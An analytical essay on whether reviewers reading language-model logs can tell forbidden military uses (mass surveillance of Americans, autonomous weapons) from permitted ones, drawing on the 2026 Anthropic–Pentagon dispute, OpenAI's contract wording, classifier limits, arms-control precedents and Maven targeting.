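# Whether Forbidden Military Uses of Language Models Can Be Told Apart from Permitted Ones

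## The usage limits and what a reviewer can see

Several American companies sell large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to the United States military. Some of these companies have tried to forbid certain uses, above all the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that pick and attack targets without human control. A *usage limit* is a rule in a contract or policy that bars a customer from using a model for a stated purpose. To enforce it, someone must be able to tell when the customer has broken it, and the obvious evidence is the text that goes into and comes out of the model.

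An analyst might give a model a dozen intelligence reports and ask for a summary of one named man's movements over the past month. The summary states that he sleeps at one address most nights, visits a market on Thursdays, and has stopped using his old phone. A colonel might want it for a briefing on local politics, or a targeting team might want it to choose the hour of a strike. The man might also be an American citizen, and the summary one of several thousand that an office is compiling on people like him. The request and the answer can read the same in all these cases. Watching citizens in bulk breaks a usage limit. The strike breaks one only if a machine rather than a person decides to fire, and the summary doesn't show who decides. Could a reviewer who read everything that went into the model and everything it returned identify the forbidden use?

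### How the military uses a language model

A language model takes in text and returns text. An *exchange* is one input and the output the model returns for it. The input usually contains more than the user's question, because software around the model adds standing instructions, earlier parts of the conversation, and documents that the user attached or a search retrieved from a database. The model normally retains nothing between exchanges, so when it appears to remember an earlier remark, the software has copied that remark into the new input. A reviewer who reads the input therefore sees everything the model worked from, except what it learned in training.

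Many deployments also connect the model to tools. The model can then return a short structured request instead of an answer, such as a request to look up a number plate in a file of vehicle sightings. The software runs the search and places the result in the next input. An *agent* is a program that lets the model repeat this loop by itself until it finishes a task. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), similarly said that Claude, Anthropic's model, can use tools to act for a user, or even autonomously, without continuing direction. One sentence from the analyst can therefore set off dozens of exchanges, most of which no person wrote and perhaps no person read.

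Military users often get a model through a contractor rather than from the company that trained it. Axios reported in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) that agencies could use Claude within the data analytics platform of Palantir, a defence software contractor. The platform ran on Amazon's cloud with accreditation at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's grade for secret material. The companies advertised it for processing large amounts of data, spotting patterns and reviewing documents, descriptions general enough to cover nearly any purpose, permitted or forbidden. On a platform like this, the user may press a button and never see the model's input, a template the contractor's engineers wrote with blanks for names and dates.

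In other settings, such as GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, the exchanges would look much like anyone's conversation with a chatbot. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who used the platform and complained of having no way to connect it to an inbox or call it from other software.

A platform can keep a *log*, which contains a copy of every exchange and details such as the user, the time and the tools called. A *reviewer*, who might work for the vendor, the government or a third party, reads the log to judge compliance. No reviewer can read millions of exchanges, so a *classifier*, a program that flags exchanges that look forbidden, usually screens them first. It typically gives each exchange a score, and its operator sets the threshold above which the software blocks the exchange or sends it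 to a person.

What Anthropic can see depends on the deployment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect activity the company considers harmful as it happens, and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, including the military, has a more limited monitor. It works something like a classifier, recording risk scores for prompts, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

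### The dispute of 2026

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to documents that The Intercept obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. By then, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare" throughout this period.

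The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept *any lawful use*, a contract standard under which a vendor can't forbid any use the law allows. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered the Pentagon to include that standard in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two.

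Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the two limits on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble such scattered data into a picture of anyone's life. He thought the law had not caught up. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower. He accepted that they might one day prove critical to national defence, but thought present models too unreliable to run them, and said that the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research. The exact wording of the two limits matters a great deal to anyone who has to check them.

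The Pentagon's objection was mainly about who decides how the military uses the model. Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on February 24 that he had other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. In a four-page memorandum of March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, argued that Anthropic wanted terms that would constrain the military beyond the law, that it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and that its model was a black box that a hostile supplier might alter or disable in the middle of an operation. Michael later traced the claim about an approval role to a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Anthropic denied seeking such a role, and the U.S. District Court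 for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it had tried to impose any restriction on operations beyond the usage policy.

Michael's worry is still understandable, because a commander who must telephone a supplier before acting has lost some control over the operation. This is the Pentagon's strongest argument against a vendor's veto, but it largely does not apply to after-the-fact review, because a reviewer who reads the log a week later and reports a breach does not delay the operation.

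Hegseth had set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. The formal designation followed on March 3, under two statutes, and the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

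OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day of the deadline. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, the company accepted use "for all lawful purposes" and listed some things its system would not do, most of them by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. On March 2, after further talks, the parties added language ruling out intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, a legal term that mainly covers citizens and lawful permanent residents. OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement.

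Anthropic meanwhile filed two lawsuits, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, and the courts ruled differently. The district court in California suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. It held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. By then, government lawyers had backed away from their claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Their remaining argument was that they did not trust the company, which the court found insufficient.

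The D.C. Circuit appeals court took distrust more seriously. On April 8, it refused to suspend the designation while the case ran. At the May 19 hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor might be justification enough, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Those two formed the majority on September 25, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Their central reason was that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

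On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the panel's ruling, if it stands, will govern how the Pentagon may treat every defence contractor (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three earlier cases. As of early December 2026, the court had not announced a decision.

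The military began moving its classified work off Anthropic's models before the litigation was resolved. Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of that work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved months earlier. Google, OpenAI and xAI have all agreed to supply models for classified networks. Whatever the courts decide, the question of how to police a usage limit now arises mostly for other companies' models.

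### What the vendors say they can see

OpenAI and Anthropic have made statements that seem to conflict on that question. OpenAI wrote that the architecture of its deployment would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It said that the model runs only in the cloud and never on devices in the field, that OpenAI operates the safety software around it and can update the classifiers, and that company staff with security clearances are "in the loop".

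In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that once Claude is running in classified environments, the company cannot access the model, change it or switch it off, and has "no visibility into how it is used". Anthropic cannot operate any classifier on the system or read its output. It can influence the model only before deployment, because a deployed model is static and any change requires training a new one and giving it to the government to test.

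Both statements could be true, since they describe different arrangements. OpenAI keeps running the service the military uses, while Anthropic delivered a model to a contractor or to the Pentagon and then had no part in running it.

They are not equally well supported, though. Anthropic's account served its interests, because a company that cannot see or access a model cannot easily sabotage it. But its opponent in court had strong reason to disprove the account and did not, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the point as undisputed. Amodei's answers elsewhere are consistent with the account. When asked whether Claude had played a part in one reported airstrike in Iran, he said that he did not know.

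OpenAI's account has faced no comparable test. The company published it a day after signing, in a post meant to answer critics. The contract has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the contract to The Intercept. The papers released on Google's and xAI's deals have no such section, which tells us little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but he was a competitor who had just lost the business, and there is no sign that he had seen the system at work.

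### Seeing the exchanges and settling the matter

Even if OpenAI's description is accurate in every detail, verification has two requirements. The company must be able to see the exchanges, and the exchanges must contain enough to show whether somebody has crossed a limit. The parties to the dispute conflated these requirements. Anthropic answered a charge of sabotage by showing that it could not see the exchanges, and OpenAI presented its ability to see them as though it were most of what verification requires.

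OpenAI argued for the second step in the case of weapons. It said that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, and that this contract provides only a cloud service. If that is right, the architecture excludes the use and no reviewer has to recognise it. OpenAI had no equivalent argument for domestic surveillance, since a cloud service can be used to compile files on citizens. For that use, it relied on its safety software, its staff, the wording of the contract and existing legal restrictions on the Pentagon. It gave no figure for how often its classifiers catch a forbidden exchange or flag a permitted one.

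The two steps also fail for different reasons and need different remedies. The parties can negotiate access. The Pentagon could clear a vendor's employees, appoint its own inspector, or open the risk scores that Claude Gov already records. But an agreement can't make the evidence itself more informative. If the summary of the named man's movements reads the same for a briefing as for unlawful surveillance, even a reviewer with full clearance can't tell from it which use was intended.

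This is a reason to consider the evidence first and assume generous access. If a reviewer who sees the whole log cannot recognise a forbidden use, one who sees only part of it will do no better. If the reviewer can recognise it from the whole log, reviewers would still need to obtain that access in practice. From here on, unless stated otherwise, the reviewer is assumed to see every input with its attached documents, every output, every tool call and its result, and the user and time for each.

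Even a reviewer with full sight sees only what happens inside the system, not *downstream use*, meaning what people or machines do with an output after it leaves the model. In the analyst's case, the reviewer would have the twelve reports and might learn from them that the man commands a militia or that he lives in Ohio. Either fact would help, but the reviewer would not see the colonel's briefing or the targeting team's meeting. Forbidden and permitted uses are *distinguishable* if they differ often enough in the record available to the reviewer for some test to separate them better than chance. A test could meet this standard and still be wrong far too often to justify accusing a military customer.

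## How to turn a usage limit into something that can be checked

To find that an office has used a model for mass surveillance of Americans, a reviewer has to establish that someone compiled or analysed information about people, that those people were Americans, that there were many of them, and that the purpose was to watch them rather than, for example, to pay their pensions. Depending on the wording of the limit, the reviewer may also have to establish whether a statute or a court allowed it. The weapons limit can be divided into separate facts in much the same way, but the finding depends almost entirely on whether a person made the decision to fire.

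A sensible first step is to list these elements and where the evidence for each would be found. Some of it is in the exchange. Some is in the system's *configuration*, the standing set-up around the model: the databases and tools it can reach, the templates that fill its input, and the programs that automatically receive its output. The rest is elsewhere, in legal files, in people's minds, or in the place where somebody acts on the answer. The table does this for the two limits as plainly stated, before any legal qualifications are added.

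| Element | Mass surveillance of Americans | Where it shows | Weapons without human control | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Compiling or analysing information about people | Exchange | Choosing a target or directing a weapon at it | Exchange |
| Person or object affected | An American | Exchange, if the documents mention citizenship; otherwise outside | A person, vehicle or building | Exchange, usually |
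| Scale | Many people | Configuration (size of the database, batch jobs), or many exchanges read together | One attack is enough | Not needed |
| Purpose | Watching people, rather than serving or paying them | Outside, unless the user states it | A real attack, rather than an exercise or a study | Outside, unless the configuration includes a live weapon |
| Legal authority | A warrant, a foreign intelligence purpose, or nothing | Outside | Any rule that demands human control | Outside |
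| Human decision afterwards | The limit does not depend on it | Not needed | Whether a person decides to fire | Outside, unless the output goes straight to a weapon |

The act is the easiest element to see but the least useful for identifying forbidden work, because permitted work involves the same act. The colonel's briefing and the unlawful file both require a summary of a man's movements. They differ mostly in the elements in the lower rows, which are the hardest for the reviewer to see.

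A system's configuration deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it changes slowly and a reviewer can inspect it once instead of reading a million exchanges. If a program feeds the model every row of a state's driver records and stores a paragraph about each driver, a reviewer can see the scale from the set-up, even though each exchange concerns one person. Configuration also helps in checking the weapons limit. If an output passes directly into a weapon's control software with no approval step, that is strong evidence that no person made the decision, whereas displaying an output on an officer's screen doesn't show how much thought the officer gave it, if any.

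### The qualifiers in OpenAI's contract

In September an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement allows no use of the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The clauses that OpenAI has published are longer than this statement, and most of the extra words make part of the limit something a reviewer cannot see.

"Intentionally" is the clearest case of a word that makes a limit harder to check. Under the language added on March 2, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Without the adverb, a reviewer would only have to find domestic surveillance in the log. The adverb means the reviewer must also find out what the user meant to do, which the log usually doesn't show. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, argued in *Military AI Policy by Contract*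 (2026) that the problem is worse because the disclosed text never defines "domestic surveillance". The parties could dispute whether the clause covers only purposeful monitoring of Americans, or also information about particular Americans that emerges as a by-product of a broader task. Compliance would then depend on how the office describes the task rather than what it produces. She thought the word "intentionally" might effectively cancel the prohibition, unless the contract defined surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or set up procedures that treat each one as a regulated event.

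Surveillance has long produced by-products of this kind. An agency that intercepts foreigners' messages also collects their correspondence with Americans, which the government calls incidental collection. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) pointed out that "incidental" here means secondary, not accidental. The government has long asserted a right to this collection. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the caveat was a "get out of jail free card". The digital rights group EFF objected to "intentionally" on the same ground.

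Intent does sometimes show in the log, though. A user who types an instruction to list every American who attended a certain protest has recorded the purpose there. With the qualifier, a reviewer can still catch blatant cases like this one, but not those in which a foreign intelligence task produces files on several hundred Americans, even though the reviewer can see every file.

The same March 2 language rules out "deliberate" tracking, surveillance or monitoring through "commercially acquired" personal information. A reviewer can check where the data came from, because a query to a file bought from a data broker appears among the tool calls. But the usefulness of this check again depends on undefined words, including "surveillance". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count it as surveillance if an office used the model to build dossiers on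 private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but Tillipman, writing as an academic, had also noticed the missing definition.

The original agreement bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". It defines the scale of the barred monitoring with the word "unconstrained" rather than with a number of people or a kind of database. Monitoring under almost any internal rule is arguably constrained, so to apply the clause a reviewer would need the office's rules and some evidence of whether the office followed them. The log contains neither. The clause also covers only private information. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including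 location, browsing and financial records bought from brokers, and that the Pentagon refused. The refused wording would have been much easier to check, because a reviewer can see how large a dataset is and where it came from.

OpenAI's staff maintained at first that their agreement already excluded this. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* (2026) reports that Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, said the agreement did not permit analysis of bulk data on Americans, and that Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do such analysis. The Intercept called Mulligan's claim false. It cited the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of Americans' location records, which the agency's lawyers had approved, and a declassified 2022 report on the government's collection of commercial data. A senior official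 at the vendor and the agency's lawyers thus took opposite views of what the law allows, and a reviewer could not determine from a log which view was right.

Whether someone is covered by "U.S. persons and nationals" depends on their immigration status. A former CIA lawyer noted in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* (2026) that the phrase leaves out undocumented immigrants and foreigners who are in the country lawfully but temporarily. Knowing that the man whose movements the analyst summarised lives in Ohio would therefore not be enough, and the reviewer would also need to know whether he holds a green card.

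Under the weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct" autonomous weapons, but the clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Whether the system acts independently depends on what happens after the output, specifically on the human decision in the table's last row. OpenAI relies here on its argument that a cloud-only service rules such weapons out. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* (2026), a guest essay by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, answered that a model in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, as a human pilot steers a drone. That seems technically right, at least where the link holds, and it weakens OpenAI's argument. But such a weapon would need a connection to the model, and a reviewer with access to the configuration could look for one.

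The condition about law and policy is a bigger obstacle to checking. Even if the reviewer finds the connection and finds that no person approved anything, showing a breach still requires identifying a rule that required human control in that case. The main candidate is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the government has described it as a flexible term whose meaning can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon. The department that wants to use the weapon decides what is appropriate. The former CIA lawyer concluded that the weapons paragraph achieves effectively nothing, since statutes and regulations forbid so little in this area. The lawyer added that a use that is only *arguably* illegal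 does not breach any clause built on lawfulness, and that courts have decided so few national security cases that not much is definitely illegal.

### OpenAI's answer, and the rule a classifier would need

OpenAI defends the wording partly by saying that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so later changes to those laws would not loosen the limits. A fixed text would help a reviewer, who could at least keep a copy of the standard. But *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues from the published language and Supreme Court precedent that OpenAI's understanding appears to be incorrect. The contract's text gives this argument some support, because the only date in the weapons paragraph, January 25, 2023, is attached to a sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to law, regulation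 and policy without a date. Tillipman was more cautious and said that nobody outside can assess how the freeze works without the full agreement.

Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on its safety software and on a right to terminate the contract if the government violates the terms. Tillipman gave termination little weight, because the conduct has already happened by the time a vendor withdraws. She thought the software might be the most meaningful protection on paper, since it could stop a forbidden use as it happened, but she questioned what would follow if it blocked a lawful one. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which she read as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

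A classifier built to detect what the contract forbids has to infer intentions and apply unsettled law using only a few pages of text. One built to detect violations of the short public version of the limits can use more visible facts, but it will flag uses that the contract permits, and the Pentagon could fairly complain. OpenAI has not published the rule its classifiers apply.

### The most that any test can gain

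The effect of the missing evidence can be stated exactly. Call the share of forbidden exchanges that a classifier flags its *detection rate*, and the share of permitted exchanges that it flags its *false alarm rate*. A classifier that ignored the text and flagged 30 per cent of exchanges at random would have a rate of 30 per cent for both, and would be useless. A classifier's usefulness depends on the gap between the two rates, and the missing evidence puts a ceiling on that gap that no improvement to the classifier can raise.

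Suppose every exchange falls into one of three types, which the reviewer can tell apart. The figures are invented.

| Type of request | Share of permitted use | Share of forbidden use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a report | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Translate a message | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Trace a person's contacts | 10% | 20% | +10 points |

A test is a choice of which types to flag. Flagging a type adds its forbidden share to the detection rate and its permitted share to the false alarm rate, so the gap between the two rates changes by the figure in the last column. The best test flags exactly the types with a positive difference. Here it flags every request to trace contacts, which covers 20 per cent of forbidden exchanges and 10 per cent of permitted ones, a gap of ten percentage points. Adding translations leaves the gap unchanged, because both rates rise by 30 points.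 Adding summaries as well brings both rates to 100 per cent and the gap to zero.

Statisticians call this ceiling the *total variation distance* between the two kinds of use. If p(x) is the share of permitted exchanges of type x and q(x) the share of forbidden ones, then for any test

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|

where the sum runs over all types. The half is there because each set of shares adds up to 100 per cent, so the positive differences and the negative ones have the same total size, and only the positive ones help. In the example the sum is 0.10 + 0 + 0.10, and half of it is 0.10. The distance runs from 0, when the two kinds of use produce identical records, to 1, when no record could come from both. Permitted and forbidden use are distinguishable whenever the distance is above zero.

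If two uses differ only in purpose, and the purpose does not affect the record, then p and q are the same for every type and the distance is zero. Every test then flags forbidden and permitted exchanges at the same rate, whether the test is a keyword filter or the most capable model available.

A richer record can raise the ceiling but never lower it. Suppose the log also records whether a contact-tracing request drew on a bulk file of purchased data. Contact-tracing requests make up 10 per cent of permitted use and 20 per cent of forbidden use, and those that drew on the file make up 2 per cent and 15 per cent. The distance rises only from 0.10 to 0.13, but the best test now flags only the requests that drew on the file, which catches 15 per cent of forbidden exchanges at a false alarm rate of 2 per cent instead of 10. Whether such rates are good enough depends heavily on how rare forbidden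 use is, which a later section works out.

Rewriting the limit can also raise the ceiling, because the wording decides which exchanges count as forbidden. Suppose an office produces 1,000 profiles of Americans from purchased data, half because it wants to monitor those people and half as by-products of foreign intelligence work, with identical text in both halves. Under a ban on *intentional* surveillance, no test can separate the 500 forbidden profiles from the 500 permitted ones. If the rule instead bans profiling Americans from purchased data, all 1,000 are forbidden, and a reviewer who can see the data source and the people's citizenship can pick them out from the office's other work. But the second rule also stops 500 profiles that the parties may never have wanted to stop, and much of the argument over drafting is about whether that is acceptable.

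### How arms control treaties handle purpose

Arms control negotiators have faced this problem for decades, because many weapons share their ingredients with ordinary industry. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water and was one of the first poison gases. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both define what they forbid by its purpose, since a ban on the substances themselves would close vaccine plants and waterworks. Both also limit *types and quantities*, so a state may hold an agent only of a kind and in an amount that a peaceful purpose would justify. The chemical treaty goes further by listing particular chemicals, requiring states to declare how much they make, and providing for factory inspections. Inspectors can find several tonnes of a nerve agent ingredient with no product to account for them, even though they can't see what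 the factory's owner intends.

The biological treaty still has no standing system of verification. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe partly explain why, with a framework that Daley (2026) applies to AI in *Proving the Negative*. They compare technologies by *distinguishability*, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from peaceful activity, and by *integration*, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Missile silos are distinctive enough for satellites to count. A fermenter may be producing beer, vaccines or biological agents, so an inspector has to go inside the building, which may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Poor distinguishability makes intrusive inspection necessary, and high integration makes states less willing to accept it. When a technology has both, states often refuse the inspections that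 would be sufficient. Daley adds that the biological negotiations also failed because of ordinary politics, including disputes about export controls.

Language models do badly on both measures. The same model drafts the colonel's briefing and the unlawful file, and the military wants to use it for nearly everything, so a log that could reveal a forbidden use would also reveal a great deal about operations. In one respect models are even worse than the fermenter, because a model can switch from permitted to forbidden work between one exchange and the next, while converting a factory takes long enough that somebody may notice.

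In other respects, the use of a language model is easier to inspect than the use of a fermenter. A platform can record every exchange with the model, while a fermenter has no comparable record of its owner's instructions. The inspector also need not be a foreign rival. These advantages make access easier, but they help little when a limit depends on something that is never recorded.

A Cold War episode suggests that usage limits might be easier to check if forbidden and permitted uses looked different. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their ballistic missiles, but the talks failed in large part because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missiles. The United States wanted inspectors on the ground to tell them apart, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s satellites had improved, and the two activities looked different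 because the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos while its larger space rockets still flew from well-known launch sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. The Pentagon could create a similar difference deliberately, for instance by running logistics and translation on a system with no connection to databases about people, so that any profiling there would stand out.

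Even then, somebody has to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

### A redraft built on observable facts

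The most detailed attempt to write the two limits differently comes from Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind after Google signed a Pentagon contract for any lawful use (OECD, *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal*, 2026). He had publicly complained that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he sent a 25-page proposal he had written, with contract language, to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who passed it to policy staff. Google signed its deal without it. Turner says that experts in military and surveillance law praised the text, but no customer has accepted it, so nobody has tested it against a real log.

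*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (Turner, 2026), the published version, has two standards and restricts where a model may run. The surveillance standard bars using AI to generate individual profiles, threat assessments, risk scores or predictions about people from *bulk data*. It exempts people who are already subjects of investigation because of facts particular to each of them, and known parties to an armed conflict. Bulk data means any dataset about a substantial number of people, however the agency acquired it, including by purchase.

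Turner's wording lets a reviewer check several elements that were hard to see under OpenAI's clauses. The act is now producing a certain kind of output, such as a risk score beside a name, which a reviewer can see. Turner also closed an obvious loophole by treating any list of identified individuals as individual output, even if a statistical method produced it. Scale now depends on the dataset rather than the number of people profiled, so a single exchange in which the model queries two million vehicle sightings and returns a threat assessment of one driver shows both the bulk source and the profile. The wording omits "intentionally", so data about Americans that an agency picked up while pursuing foreigners gets the same protection as any other data about them. The strictest rules cover everybody on U.S. soil as well as citizens and permanent residents elsewhere, so the reviewer would not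 need to check whether the man in Ohio has a green card.

The exchange alone still doesn't show whether a use is legally authorized, but somebody can check that elsewhere. For people in the protected group, the standard requires an order for that individual from a federal judge or a judge of the foreign intelligence court. If the platform required users to enter the order's number before running a profile, a reviewer could compare the log with the court's records. Checking whether an order exists would be far easier than deciding whether some monitoring was "unconstrained".

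Other parts of the standard are no easier to check than the clauses they would replace. "Substantial number" needs a figure. Before an office subjects anyone to sustained analysis, a person must establish a factual basis from sources independent of the AI output that first flagged them, but a reviewer would probably see only the analysis and not those sources. The exceptions are a bigger weakness. In areas of active armed conflict abroad, the framework permits analysis that helps to tell fighters from civilians, if the output serves to reduce the targeting of civilians and not to enlarge the pool of targets. The same list of names could serve either purpose, so a reviewer would again have to judge purpose and downstream use, which the main rule had removed from consideration.

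The weapons standard is harder to check. It requires an identifiable person to form an "independent judgment" about each engagement, and no log records whether a judgment was independent. Turner proposes examining the conditions under which people decide. A system fails the standard if it produces recommendations too quickly, or in too great a volume, for anyone to evaluate them properly, even when a human nominally approves each one. The reviewing body would consider the ratio of recommendations to reviewers, the time per decision, the quality of the information and the design of the interface, much of which can be measured. If a system sends 400 recommendations an hour to two officers, for example, each officer has 18 seconds per target on average.

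Turner declined to turn those factors into fixed thresholds because the right amount of control depends on the use, and the framework warns against findings that rest on a single figure such as average review time. That is reasonable, because 18 seconds of review may be ample for an empty radar site and far too little for an occupied house. But without fixed thresholds, two honest reviewers could disagree about the same figures. To narrow that gap, the framework would require the customer to disclose its legal analysis of how it will use the system, and a neutral auditor would verify compliance. The former CIA lawyer also favoured procedure, and wanted vendors to be able to review novel uses and withdraw their product from bad ones. A reviewer can easily check whether a customer submitted a use for review. But requiring review before each new use comes close to the approval role that the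 Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking, so such a requirement may be among the hardest limits to get into a contract.

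## Recognising targeting support

The weapons limit forbids only machines that pick a target and attack it with no person in control. In *targeting*, military staff decide what to attack, in what order and with which weapon. A language model can help with nearly all of this work without breaking the limit. Most of the exchanges a reviewer reads from a targeting office will therefore be about killing people and be permitted.

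### From information to a strike

The steps have different names in different services but run roughly as follows. Staff *find* objects that might be worth attacking, such as vehicles in a satellite image. They *identify* the objects, establishing that the vehicles are missile launchers and not fuel trucks. They *prioritise* the targets, because there are usually more of them than aircraft. They estimate the harm an attack would do to civilians, and lawyers check that the law of war allows the attack. A commander *approves* the target, a crew or a weapon *engages* it, and afterwards somebody *assesses the damage* and decides whether to strike again.

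The Pentagon finds objects in images and video mainly with *computer vision*, programs trained to recognise them. A language model can take in thousands of these detections and look for patterns over time, or read intercepted messages that help identify what a building is for. It can rank candidate targets against a commander's stated aims and give reasons for the ranking. For the check for civilian harm, it can collect everything in the files about schools and clinics near a site and draft the paragraph the lawyer reads. It can also fill in the approval form, draft the order to fire, and compare reports from before and after the strike.

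Mistakes in the civilian check can kill many people. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not cover whether any software helped choose the school as a target.

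The weapons limit concerns only approval and engagement. The model does most of its work in the earlier steps, so a reviewer who reads its exchanges sees much of the process but little of approval or engagement.

### Maven and the Iran campaign

Staff can now carry out most of these steps in one program, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a think-tank explainer based partly on unpublished Palantir documents, describes how it works. Computer vision finds an object in a live video feed and draws a yellow box around it. The user selects the object, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same screen. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of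 more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Language models came later. Palantir's tools let staff ask questions about documents they have uploaded, set up assistants with access to an organisation's data, and build automatic functions that call a model. CSIS quotes an unnamed official who credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. This one official's estimate comes with no explanation of how it was measured.

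The scale of Maven's use in Iran is fairly well established. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after a month. Klare reported that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. There is also good evidence that Claude was the language model inside Maven at the time. Palantir had announced its partnership with Anthropic in 2024, and CSIS found that Anthropic had supplied Maven's language model capabilities up to the time of the strikes.

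Claude's own role is much less certain. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". According to the Washington Post, as relayed by The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* attributes the claim about ranking to two unnamed sources, only one of whom said that AI tools also assessed the results of strikes.

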